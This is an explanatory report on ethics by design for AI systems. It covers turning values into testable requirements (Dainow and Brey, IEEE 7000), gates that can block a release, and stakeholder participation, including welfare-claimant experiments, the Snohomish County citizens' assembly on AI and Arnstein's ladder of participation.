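# Ethics by design for AI systems: requirements, stakeholder participation and monitoring after release

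## What ethics by design means and where the idea came from

Ethics by design is a way of building technology, particularly AI systems, in which developers treat ethical requirements like any other engineering requirement and keep working on them for as long as the system exists. The team decides early what the system must and must not do to people, writes these requirements down in a form that someone can check, builds and tests the system against them, and keeps checking after release. *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as working ethics into each stage of a technology's life to limit the harm it does. A more familiar practice is to review a project's ethics once, at the start or just before release.

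### The premise

Ethics by design rests on the claim that engineers' choices have moral consequences, some of which arise in almost every use of the product. For example, an app coded to collect personal data and pass it on without consent violates its users' privacy, whoever they are and whatever they use it for.

Some philosophers hold that technology is more or less neutral and that ethical problems come from the people who use it. Jansen and colleagues reply that design and use are too closely connected to separate, because designers' choices reflect their own preferences and biases as well as the economic and political pressures around them.

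Friedman, Kahn and Borning of the University of Washington take a more moderate position in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. They argue that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but that how people use it depends on their goals. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a pillow. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation hold its staff to account but makes privacy difficult.

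Ethics by design needs only this moderate version, in which good design makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, because the people who use a system can undo the designers' work. The EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for research grant applicants, warns that the way an organisation deploys or uses a system may change its ethical characteristics. Developers who stop checking at release will miss such changes.

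### Where the idea came from

Friedman and colleagues were writing about value sensitive design, a method that dates from the 1990s, according to *About VSD*. It combines analysis of the values at stake, research on the people concerned, and technical work, and designers repeat each part as the others produce new findings. One early project was about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. Researchers drew up criteria for informed consent and used them to assess the cookie controls in Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. The controls had improved between 1995 and 1999, but a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The team then built new controls for the Mozilla browser, including a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived. Evaluations during the project led them to add minimal distraction as a criterion,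 because people who face too many requests for consent begin to answer without thinking.

Privacy by design applied a similar idea to a single value. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, led its development from the mid-1990s. In *The 7 Foundational Principles*, she asks for systems that protect people's privacy even if they do nothing, and that keep protecting it until the organisation destroys the data. Privacy should be built into the architecture, "not bolted on as an add-on". She also rejects most trade-offs between privacy and other goals as unnecessary. That optimism is harder to sustain when a design has to serve many values, as the shared calendar suggests. Friedman and colleagues expect conflicts and treat them as constraints within which designers and stakeholders look for a workable solution.

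The phrase "ethics by design" began to gain ground around 2018, when two papers at the same conference used it in different senses. In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) used it for methods that would let an autonomous system reason about the ethics of its own decisions and keep its behaviour within moral bounds, making the system itself the ethical agent. They asked whether people can, or should, build such a system, and insisted that the humans who design, deploy or use it remain accountable. D'Aquin and colleagues used the phrase for bringing ethical principles into the process by which people develop AI. This second meaning prevailed, and it is the one used in this report.

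Politicians took up the phrase before anyone had worked out a full method. In February 2019 the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI and robotics by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. Parliament's official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, includes the demand that any AI model deployed "should have ethics by design".

The method came from two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA. SHERPA's policy recommendation, *Ethics by Design*, argued that researchers on EU-funded AI projects lacked ethical awareness and specific guidance, so the EU risked paying for harmful systems. SHERPA produced a first set of development guidelines, and SIENNA (2021) published an improved version with proposals for research ethics and training. This work led to a guidance note for the European Commission, dated 25 November 2021. *Ethics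 By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) sets out five steps for turning six general values into tasks for developers.

The note is not official EU guidance, according to a disclaimer on its second page; applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, need not follow it. By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes data protection by design a legal duty. The note was also based on little experience. Jansen and colleagues, including Brey, had acknowledged a month earlier that few actual use cases existed. Two SHERPA training courses that October drew 39 and 31 people.

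AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) keeps the 2021 note's definition and explicitly includes monitoring. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) examines the context files that developers use to give standing instructions to coding agents, AI systems that write software for them. One such instruction is "Build systems that are accessible, ethical, and fair." The agent receives this instruction before it writes the software, but the instruction doesn't give anyone a way to tell whether the software complies.

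### How it differs from review, ethicists and principles

Horizon Europe uses both a one-off review and ethics by design. Applicants with an AI project answer a list of questions before the work begins. Jansen and colleagues reproduce the questions, which cover whether the system could discriminate against people, replaces or influences human decisions, could damage society or the environment, or involves weapons. An applicant who answers yes may have to explain how the project will reduce the risk. The reviewers judge a plan because the system does not exist yet. With ethics by design, the project team then tracks, throughout development, the risks the reviewers identified.

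It also moves most of the responsibility from outside reviewers to the developers, which seems to me its weakest point as a safeguard. Dainow and Brey try to compensate by asking each organisation to name people who oversee the ethical work and have authority to enforce their decisions. They say this could be a part-time role for a senior developer in a small firm. That developer may find it hard to delay a release that everyone else wants, so the independent audits the note also calls for matter a good deal.

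Another approach places ethicists in development teams. Dainow and Brey welcome them, particularly for judging a system's objectives and assessing its risks, but do not want the method to depend on them. Most ethicists know too little about AI development to tell an engineer what to change, and most engineers have no training in ethical analysis. Dainow and Brey therefore propose giving developers ready-made tasks for routine problems, such as biased data, and keeping open-ended deliberation for problems specific to the project. However, the team must still judge which problems are routine, and may get this wrong without an ethicist.

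Ethics by design starts from lists of principles, such as those from the OECD and UNESCO, and adds the instructions they lack. SHERPA described its guidelines as "operational", meaning ready for use in development. Following the instructions takes time, since the 2021 note is 28 pages long and a team is meant to adapt dozens of tasks to its own way of working. Proponents reply that a project can take several person-years of work, so even half a percent of that time would give a team weeks for these tasks.

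### Which systems, and which people

Two kinds of AI system raise these questions in different forms. A decision system scores, ranks or selects people or cases for a specific purpose, such as choosing which welfare applications to investigate or rating loan applicants. Its developers know roughly what it will do and to whom. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can serve many uses that its developer did not choose. One company may train it, another build a product on it, and a third offer that product to the public, so no single team sees the whole process. Dainow and Brey hold an organisation responsible for the ethical state of any system it uses, even one that somebody else built. This rule is sensible, but a buyer can follow it only if the developer discloses enough about the system.

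A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses or is affected by a system. Affected people are the stakeholders the system acts on, whether or not they chose to use it. The people affected by a decision system are usually not its users. When a caseworker reads an applicant's score, for example, the caseworker is the user and the applicant is the affected person. A chatbot normally affects its user, but it also affects a stranger whose private details appear in an answer.

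Designers have often overlooked people who are affected by a system but never use it. Friedman and colleagues call these people indirect stakeholders. They give the example of computerised medical records, which designers built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy. Their own research group was studying whether a live video view of a public plaza would benefit workers in windowless offices when it realised that the people crossing the plaza had not agreed to be shown. The researchers surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo.

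The category of indirect stakeholders can stretch to include everyone alive, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. Even a careful list of stakeholders will have gaps, and Dainow and Brey warn that ethical problems often arise because a system reaches people "who were never expected to be impacted".

### The stages of a system's life, and why to start early

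Ethical work takes place at eight stages. Dainow and Brey treat the first six as development, cover use in a separate part, and mention withdrawal only briefly. Teams rarely go through the stages in order, and many return to design or data several times.

| Stage | What people settle | Example of ethical work |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Change or drop an aim that conflicts with basic values |
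| Requirements | What it must do, and with what staff and budget | Assess the risks to people and name who handles each one |
| Design | The overall architecture | Plan how the system will record decisions and how a person can override them |
| Data | What information goes in | Assume the data is biased or incomplete until tests show otherwise |
| Building | The working system | Check the algorithm for bias and document the choices made |
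| Testing | Whether it meets its requirements | Treat an ethical failure as seriously as a bug |
| Use | How it operates on real cases | Monitor its effects and give people a way to complain |
| Withdrawal | How it goes out of service | Destroy personal data securely |

The main reason to start with the early stages in the table is that some properties, such as logging, are very hard to add later. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to choose applications for investigation, and a year later an applicant asks why hers was chosen. To answer, the office needs the data the model received that day, the version then running, the score, and a note of what the caseworker did with it. If the system wasn't built to store these things, the office cannot recover them later. Adding logging for future cases is also awkward, because many separate parts of the system have to write to the log. Dainow and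 Brey therefore place the recording of decisions in the design stage, and ask that developers be able, where possible, to return to an earlier state of the system and work out what it would have done.

Early in a project, a team is freest to change the design but knows least about the system's effects. Dainow and Brey accept that in many projects the ethical issues may become apparent only after deployment. Friedman and colleagues advise designing systems so that they can be changed later. Their example is UrbanSim, a simulation of city growth. Its developers kept the component models separate and stored the results in a database so that they could add a new measure when residents or planners raised an unforeseen concern.

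Despite the advice to start early, *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) describes ethics in AI development as frequently a late intervention or an audit after the fact. The professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) wanted it in the earliest stages, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that organisations which add AI to existing processes often lack the data structures, checkpoints and feedback loops to run it safely. These interviews and arguments suggest that starting early is sensible, but they do not show how much harm it prevents. Starting early also does not solve every problem. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) cites a finding by Shahin and colleagues that developers have fewer methods for handling human values in coding and testing than in requirements and design.

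## Turning values into requirements that can be tested

Engineers cannot build "fairness" or "privacy" into a system, and testers cannot check for them, until someone has said what the words mean for that system. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes this work as a chain with three levels. Values are at the top. Norms come next and state what respecting a value involves in a given setting. Design requirements are at the bottom and state properties that the system or its development process must have and that someone can check. People can also follow the chain upwards, asking what a puzzling requirement in an old specification is for to recover the value behind it.

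How a team defines a value can change the product. Van de Poel's example is a health app that has to respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a time. If privacy means control, users must be able to choose who sees their data and change their minds later, so the developers need an interface for these choices and a database to record them. If privacy means contextual integrity, information should go only where people find it appropriate, such as to their doctor but not to their employer. The developers then have to set those rules beforehand and build them in. An app could pass every test for secrecy and still give users no say over who sees the data it keeps.

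Several recent proposals use similar steps to turn values into requirements. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes organisations as struggling to turn principles into requirements they can act on, and presents a hierarchy from broad design goals to measurable product specifications. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) turns values into indicators and enforceable constraints. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds a notation that links each of a system's goals to the value it serves, which helps analysts notice when two goals conflict.

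### Dainow and Brey's five steps

Dainow and Brey do the upper part of this work in advance. They start from six values and supply general requirements for each, including these:

| Value | One of its requirements |
|---|---|
| Human agency | Operators, and users where possible, can intervene in the system's basic operations |
| Privacy and data governance | People can audit how the organisation acquires, stores and uses data |
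| Fairness | The team specifies how it will make data about people representative |
| Individual, social and environmental well-being | The system does not make workplaces less safe |
| Transparency | Users know that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Accountability and oversight | The team documents how it will detect, stop and prevent harmful effects |

Some of these are properties of the finished system, while others apply to the way the team works. A development team applies the method in five steps:

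1. The team assesses the system's purpose against the six values. If the aim is fundamentally incompatible with them, the project should not go ahead. If a violation is minor or very unlikely, work can continue, but the team has to plan how to avoid it and how to notice it early.
2. The team "instantiates" the values, which means stating the properties this system needs in order to respect them. The stakes matter here. Dainow and Brey hold that a system for approving personal loans must explain each decision in a form people can read, whereas one that manages appointments has less need to.
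3. The team maps each requirement to concrete tasks. A task may add a feature, rule one out or set up a procedure, such as a formal check of the data for bias before anyone uses it.
4. The team fits the tasks into its own way of working, by deciding where in its usual process to handle each requirement.
5. The team carries out the tasks while it builds the system. This is most of the work.

Dainow and Brey list 63 tasks across the six development phases: two for setting the system's objectives, five for specifying requirements, 21 for high-level design, six for data, 21 for detailed design and construction, and eight for testing. Two-thirds of the tasks fall in the two design phases. The tasks vary greatly in size. For a system that responds to speech and could hurt someone, developers must include an "emergency stop" voice command, which a tester can try in a minute. Another task is to consider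 all possible negative impacts on relevant groups, which has no natural end.

Many tasks involve keeping records, and developers can use existing formats for some of them. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Dainow and Brey recommend datasheets for assessing the ethical characteristics of data, and model cards to help make a system explainable. A datasheet might show that a dataset contains almost no one over 70, but the team still has to decide whether that rules the data out.

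### One requirement from start to finish

The method's own example is the requirement that users must know they are dealing with an AI. This would apply, for instance, to a company building a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their bills.

At the objectives phase, the team checks that the system's purpose is compatible with the requirement. A billing assistant passes easily, but a product whose selling point is that customers mistake it for a person would fail, because its purpose is to deceive them.

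The team specifies two requirements. The system must have a way of telling users that it is an AI, and its interface and output must, as far as possible, contain nothing that would make people mistake it for a human.

During high-level design, the team checks every planned feature for anything that could mislead users. It might find that the chatbot has a human first name, a photograph of a smiling employee and an artificial delay that looks like typing. The team removes some of these features, adds an explanation to others, and plans a component to notify users.

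The designers' example has no task for the data phase, but this team would be wise to add one. If it trains the chatbot on transcripts of human call-centre staff, the model may learn to present itself as human, for example by mentioning a lunch break to customers.

During detailed design and construction, the developers build the notice, perhaps as a message at the start of the conversation or a form that the user has to accept.

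Engineers then test that the notice appears when it should, and researchers ask people who have used the chatbot what they thought they were talking to. Asking users matters because, as Dainow and Brey point out, people who do not know the word "chatbot" can mistake even a labelled one for a human. If users have misunderstood, the team has a fault to fix, even though the notice worked as specified.

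Dainow and Brey do not say how many users may mistake the AI for a person. Suppose that 12 of 200 test users, or 6%, believed they were talking to a person. A team that had set a limit of 5% beforehand would have to change the design, whereas a team with no limit could call the result a success. The overall rate may also hide a problem if most of the 12 were elderly. A more testable requirement would be that at least 95% of users overall, and at least 90% in each age group, say afterwards that they were dealing with an AI. The figures are a matter of judgement, but the team should choose them before it sees the results.

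### IEEE 7000: starting from the people concerned

Under IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, each project draws its values from its own stakeholders instead of from a fixed list. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group replied to more than a thousand comments before IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. IEEE now shares a version with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, titled *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022). The underlying method is value-based engineering. Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the working group, and Winkler describe it clearly and favourably in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (2022).

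The project team and a broad group of stakeholders begin with three questions, each based on a moral theory:

- What values would the system promote or damage if people used it on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
- How would it affect the character of the people concerned in the long term? (virtue ethics)
- Which principles that team members want society to keep would it affect? (duty ethics)

A team can add a question from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology, which supports using more than one theory.

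In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average in response to these questions. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. The team groups such answers under a few core values and consults law and philosophy for aspects the stakeholders missed. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups.

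For each aspect of a core value, the team writes what the standard calls an ethical value requirement. Informed consent, for example, is one aspect of privacy. The requirement might be that users can easily give consent after reading information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople understand. The team then asks what could prevent this and designs a control against each threat. If the threat is that people will not read a long legal text, the control might be a short summary tested on laypeople. Spiekermann and Winkler encourage teams to include measurable thresholds so that testers can check whether the system meets them. The team records the whole chain from value to control in a document called the Value Register, using numbers to link the parts.

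Some of these requirements have little to do with software. One case concerned an app that tracked where older customers were in a fashion shop so that they could call for help. The app could help only if the shop employed enough staff to answer the calls.

Spiekermann and Winkler use the same shop to argue against starting from a list of principles. Students who had read such a list, which included privacy, named privacy as the app's most important ethical issue. Another group had not read the list but visited the shop and talked to older customers. These students concluded that helpfulness mattered most, and that customers cared less about privacy when they got help in return. The comparison suggests that the list narrowed the first group's thinking but doesn't prove it, because only the second group met the customers.

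The contrast with Dainow and Brey is also smaller than it appears. IEEE 7000 requires leaders to consider existing ethical guidelines when they rank the values, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect laws and human rights agreements to move privacy back up the shop's ranking. A project that follows the standard is therefore likely to include most of the familiar values, plus some that a general list would miss. AI4People combines the two approaches by asking for both an inventory of established principles and a participatory search for values.

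Most of the evidence for IEEE 7000 comes from people who helped develop it. Spiekermann and Winkler report that value-based engineering detected ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. The figure counts harms that participants thought of, so it does not show that the resulting products did less damage. In the telemedicine case, the company had already fixed its business purpose, and managers were not very willing to change it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method brought an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and said he would definitely use it again.

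### Recording a conflict between two values

Two requirements can each be reasonable and still be hard to satisfy together. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle conflicting values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total, or set a minimum for each value and accept a design that meets every minimum. They can also find another adequate interpretation of one of the values, or invent a design that removes the conflict. IEEE 7000 relies on ranking and does not treat core values as trade-offs. Developers can use a ranking to decide what to work on first, but it is less useful when people are entitled to a minimum of each value.

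A company that makes software for ranking job applicants needs to know their ethnic origins to test whether the software ranks people of some origins lower than it should. But its privacy requirement, data minimisation, is to collect only the data that the system needs, and the ranking does not need this information. Dainow and Brey say that developers should never use data minimisation to hide bias, and that they should deal with bias without harming privacy rights.

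To put both values on a common scale, the company would have to decide how much of one person's privacy is worth another person's fair chance of a job, and it is hard to see how it could justify the figure. It is better to try first to avoid the conflict by testing with synthetic applicants, which are artificial records that describe no real person. The team can check this test by planting a known bias in a copy of the model. If the test misses the bias, the team can reconsider what privacy requires. If privacy means contextual integrity rather than secrecy, the company may share data on applicants' ethnicity with the people who run the bias test, but with no one else.

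EU law now takes a similar approach. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes recruitment software of this kind as high-risk. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be inadequate for the purpose, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The provider must also limit reuse, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The company has to meet all of these conditions, as the law firm DLA Piper notes. The EU's data protection bodies had insisted on strict necessity in a joint opinion in January 2026, which the National Law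 Review summarises.

The company's record of its decision might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Testing for ethnic bias needs data that the privacy requirement would exclude |
| Alternative tried | Synthetic applicants, but the test missed a bias that the team had planted |
| Decision | Invite applicants to state their ethnic origin, for bias testing only |
| Reason | Without the data, the team cannot tell whether the software ranks some groups unfairly low |
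| Conditions to test | Recruiters and the ranking model have no access to the data; the company deletes it once it has corrected any bias |
| Remaining risks | A leak would expose sensitive data; applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who do |
| Responsibility | A named manager, who reviews the decision before each new round of collection |

The record is useful because an outsider can check most of it. An auditor could repeat the synthetic test, or log in as a recruiter and try to open the data. The Value Register in IEEE 7000 serves the same purpose by letting an organisation reconstruct why it took a decision. The checklist at the end of Dainow and Brey's note is less helpful. The team explains how it will reduce a risk only in the "no" column, so a team that ticks "yes" for avoiding bias does not have to mention what it gave up to do so.

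### Objections, and what remains vague

One objection to Dainow and Brey's method is that they chose the values in advance. They reply that international guidelines largely agree on the six values, many of which correspond to human rights, and that a team can add or remove values. This is a fair defence of the list as a minimum. However, people can agree on the word "privacy" without agreeing on which of Van de Poel's three meanings to use, and some choices depend on values outside the list. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants responded in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian assistant from Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. The first answer favours compassion and the second toughness, but either could be defended as serving well-being.

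Critics also say the method leaves too little room for reflection. Its designers reply that the standard tasks are meant for routine issues, and that an early impact assessment should identify the special issues that need deliberation. They add that many of the standard tasks, such as consulting stakeholders, themselves involve reflection.

The distinction between routine and difficult issues is practical, but an issue can move from one category to the other. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI is routine for a billing chatbot but ethically difficult for a companion chatbot used by people with dementia, who may forget the notice within minutes. A team that has classed the issue as routine may not look at it again, so it would make sense to sort the issues again whenever the intended users change.

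The third complaint is that the method is cumbersome. The designers reply that the time is small compared with a whole project and that a team has to learn the method only once. They also hope that computer science degrees will eventually teach it. These replies address the effort of learning the method better than the effort of following it. Logs, extra tests and documentation take work in every project, and the designers advise teams to allow slack in the schedule while they learn. The Yoma estimate concerns IEEE 7000 and measures a change in approach rather than hours of work, but it also suggests that taking values seriously involves more than a few additional tasks.

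A larger weakness in practice is that Dainow and Brey tell developers what to do but mostly not how to do it. They do this deliberately, so that the requirements can apply to any AI system, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. The requirements therefore rely heavily on phrases such as "when relevant" and "as much as possible". For example, a system must not "unduly or unfairly" reduce people's well-being, but the developer has to decide what counts as undue. The published note even contains what appears to be a reviewer's comment, left in by mistake, asking for recommendations tailored to different types of data.

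More precise wording would solve only part of the problem. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes norms, which are conditions to fulfil, from values, which are objectives to pursue. A system can fulfil every condition and still serve the underlying value poorly, so someone has to keep checking whether the conditions are adequate. In the billing example, users might all know that they are talking to an AI but not know that it often gets refunds wrong. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the open challenges for its approach.

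### Checks that can stop a release

In *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, Jasper Kyle Catapang tries to replace vague instructions with enforced limits. Catapang criticises Dainow and Brey's method for its fixed values, qualitative tasks and dependence on voluntary adoption. The alternative divides an AI system's life into data, training, deployment and monitoring stages, each with three "gates". A metric gate compares measurements with numerical thresholds, a governance gate checks legal and procedural duties, and an eco gate checks energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

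The gates run inside the automated process that developers already use to build and release software. The developers' tools send the measurements to a gate, which returns a decision to pass, block or throttle (limit) the system, along with the reasons and a signed record. A blocked version cannot move to the next stage until the team fixes the problem and reruns the check.

Catapang's main example is a multilingual customer-service chatbot. Each language must make up at least 10% of the training data. Before release, the chatbot's average score on an automated test for toxic language must be below 0.05. After release, more than five reports of harm in a month trigger retraining.

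Another example shows why thresholds need care. A chatbot recommends refunds for 65% of customers in one group and 55% in another, a difference of 0.10. Catapang writes that this would trigger action under a rule that flags differences greater than 0.1, but that rule would not flag a difference of exactly 0.1. Chance also affects the measured difference. If each group contained 200 customers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.5 to 19.5 percentage points. Catapang asks for confidence intervals in the fuller version of the metric gate, but a team would still have to decide whether to block a release when the interval contains the limit.

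Numbers also cover only some of the values. Dignity has no obvious measure, and Catapang leaves matters such as consent and the approval of high-risk uses to people's judgement at the governance gates. An organisation that wants to release quickly can also set lenient thresholds. Catapang acknowledges this risk and proposes independent review and written reasons for each threshold, which would help if the reviewers have the authority to refuse.

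Catapang's paper presents a design for the gates and a plan for evaluating them, but no experimental results, and Catapang states that the design's effectiveness is untested. The plan fixes the measures of success in advance so that evaluators cannot adjust the thresholds to suit the results. The main measures are how often the gates block a safe system and how often they let a risky one through.

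## Who takes part and how much power they get

Thresholds, rankings and definitions of privacy depend on judgement, and the people who build a system usually have less to lose from a bad judgement than the people it scores. Proponents of ethics by design therefore want stakeholders to take part. A team that agrees has to decide whom to invite and whether these people will make any decisions or only comment on them.

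### Whom to list, and who can speak for them

A practical way to list stakeholders is to follow one case through the system. Suppose a welfare office plans a model that selects applications for investigation. Developers build it, a manager buys it and caseworkers read its scores. Applicants wait while the office investigates, and the delay also affects their children and any landlord they owe rent. People who never apply because they fear a false accusation are easy to miss, since the office has no record of them.

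The team will list more people than it can invite. Friedman and colleagues' rule is to give priority to people the system affects strongly, which would put applicants first, but teams often choose whoever is easiest to reach. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had run participatory AI projects. One, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, said the team began with "the people we could easily contact" and left out the people it most wanted to benefit.

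Other teams ask somebody else to speak for the affected people. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children, actors for patients, and a technology company's employees for users of a similar background. This saves time, and an employee may spot a problem that is obvious to anyone who grew up in the same circumstances. But it works only if the stand-ins know what the people they represent want.

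*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested whether people have this knowledge, using three online experiments with 3,249 participants in total.

The first study involved 987 people in the US and was representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Of the participants, 20% were claiming welfare. They compared a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. They rated 36 such trade-offs from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest predicted the other group's answers.

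Claimants' own ratings were on average 5.9 points less favourable to the AI than non-claimants'. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, in effect assuming that claimants felt as they did. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

The second experiment had 1,462 participants in the UK, 48% of them claiming Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. This time the researchers paid people £0.03 for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' predictions were off by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits or knew someone who was claiming. A team that asks non-claimants to stand in for claimants may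 therefore gain little by choosing people with that sort of experience.

Some of the UK participants also learned that a rejected claimant could appeal to a public servant. The Max Planck Society's press summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes a slight increase in trust, but the paper reports no significant effect on preferences. The right of appeal did not settle claimants' doubts about the AI, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

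In the third experiment, 800 people in the US, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Compared with non-claimants, claimants gave speed about half the weight and accuracy slightly less weight. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both, while claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. Greater worry about mistakes is therefore too simple an explanation for claimants' dislike of AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise, and a team would have to ask claimants what these are.

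The differences are modest, and participants made hypothetical choices in an online survey. Even so, the non-claimants' error in the first two experiments matters because it makes a system look more acceptable to claimants than it is. An average over the whole population has a similar problem, because non-claimants far outnumber claimants.

### Four ways to recruit

An open call is the cheapest method. The organiser announces a meeting or puts a form online, and anyone interested can respond. Mackey Guenther, who used to collect residents' views for the city of Edmonds, Washington, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners are often overrepresented in such exercises, while younger working families are absent (*Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026).

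A team can also recruit through interest groups, such as a claimants' union or a disability charity. These groups can reach people who would ignore a letter from the government. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations in Montréal on a dataset for generating images of public spaces. The organisations' communities defined 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria. But a group's leaders may not share its members' views, and recruiting through groups leaves out people who belong to none.

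Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents study an issue and vote on recommendations, usually choose their members by stratified random selection. An assembly typically has 30 to 150 members (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). Organisers first invite residents, often a random sample, and then hold a lottery among those who are interested. In a stratified lottery, they draw members so that the panel matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and district. This corrects for some of the difference between people who reply and people who don't, but only on the characteristics the organisers chose.

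Random selection also represents small groups poorly. If a system affects 3% of residents, a randomly chosen panel of 40 has about a 30% chance (0.97 to the power 40) of including no affected people, and a 37% chance of including exactly one, who would have to speak for all the others. The panel would need 99 members to bring the chance of having no affected people below 5%.

The remedy is over-sampling, which means reserving more places for affected people than their share of the population. An organiser could fill eight of the 40 places from a separate lottery among welfare applicants. The panel would then no longer mirror the population, since welfare applicants would have 20% of the votes but make up only 3% of residents. The other 32 members could still outvote them. Publishing the affected members' votes separately would help keep their objections visible.

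Which method to use depends on the question. A general random sample makes sense for a county's overall AI policy, because the policy concerns every resident. Reserved places matter much more for a model that scores welfare applicants.

### A random assembly in Snohomish County

Over three weekends in May and June 2026, a civic assembly (also called a citizens' assembly) considered how the government of Snohomish County, Washington, should use AI. The county has more than 870,000 residents. Civic Genius, part of the nonprofit National Civic League, organised the assembly with money from five foundations.

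According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers mailed 15,000 letters to randomly selected addresses and used a tool called Panel to draw a representative sample from the replies. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that the organisers hand-delivered about 250 more letters to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. Of the 40 people selected, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. Losing a quarter of the members can make the group less representative, so organisers should also check who has left.

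The members heard from academics, lawyers, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They then wrote proposals in small groups and commented on each other's work with sticky notes. They debated what error rate to allow, which is the kind of threshold an engineering team has to set. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was more appropriate.

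A recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass, and 35 did. They included keeping final decisions with humans, disclosing when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, and having an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24.

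The organisers also controlled what the assembly discussed. KNKX reports that Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres and found the facilitators "very dismissive". Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, said they had to keep to the remit, which was the specific question the council wanted guidance on (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. A narrow remit makes it easier to finish in three weekends, but whoever writes it makes one of the main decisions, what to discuss, before the assembly meets.

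### Arnstein's ladder

The council had promised to receive the recommendations but not to adopt them. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US government, drew attention to this difference in 1969. Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* uses examples from American housing and anti-poverty programmes to rank eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. From the bottom, they are:

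1. Manipulation: officials use a committee to win support for their plan.
2. Therapy: officials try to correct the participants instead of the problem.
3. Informing: officials explain their plans, with no channel for a reply.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions but need not act on them.
5. Placation: citizens advise, and officials judge whether the advice is acceptable.
6. Partnership: citizens negotiate with officials.
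7. Delegated power: citizens hold most of the votes on a decision or can block it.
8. Citizen control: citizens run the programme.

Arnstein calls the first two rungs non-participation and the next three tokenism. Only the top three give citizens real power. The main formats for participation in AI projects fit on the ladder roughly as follows. Arnstein places surveys under consultation and gives hand-picked boards as an example of placation. The other placements are a matter of judgement.

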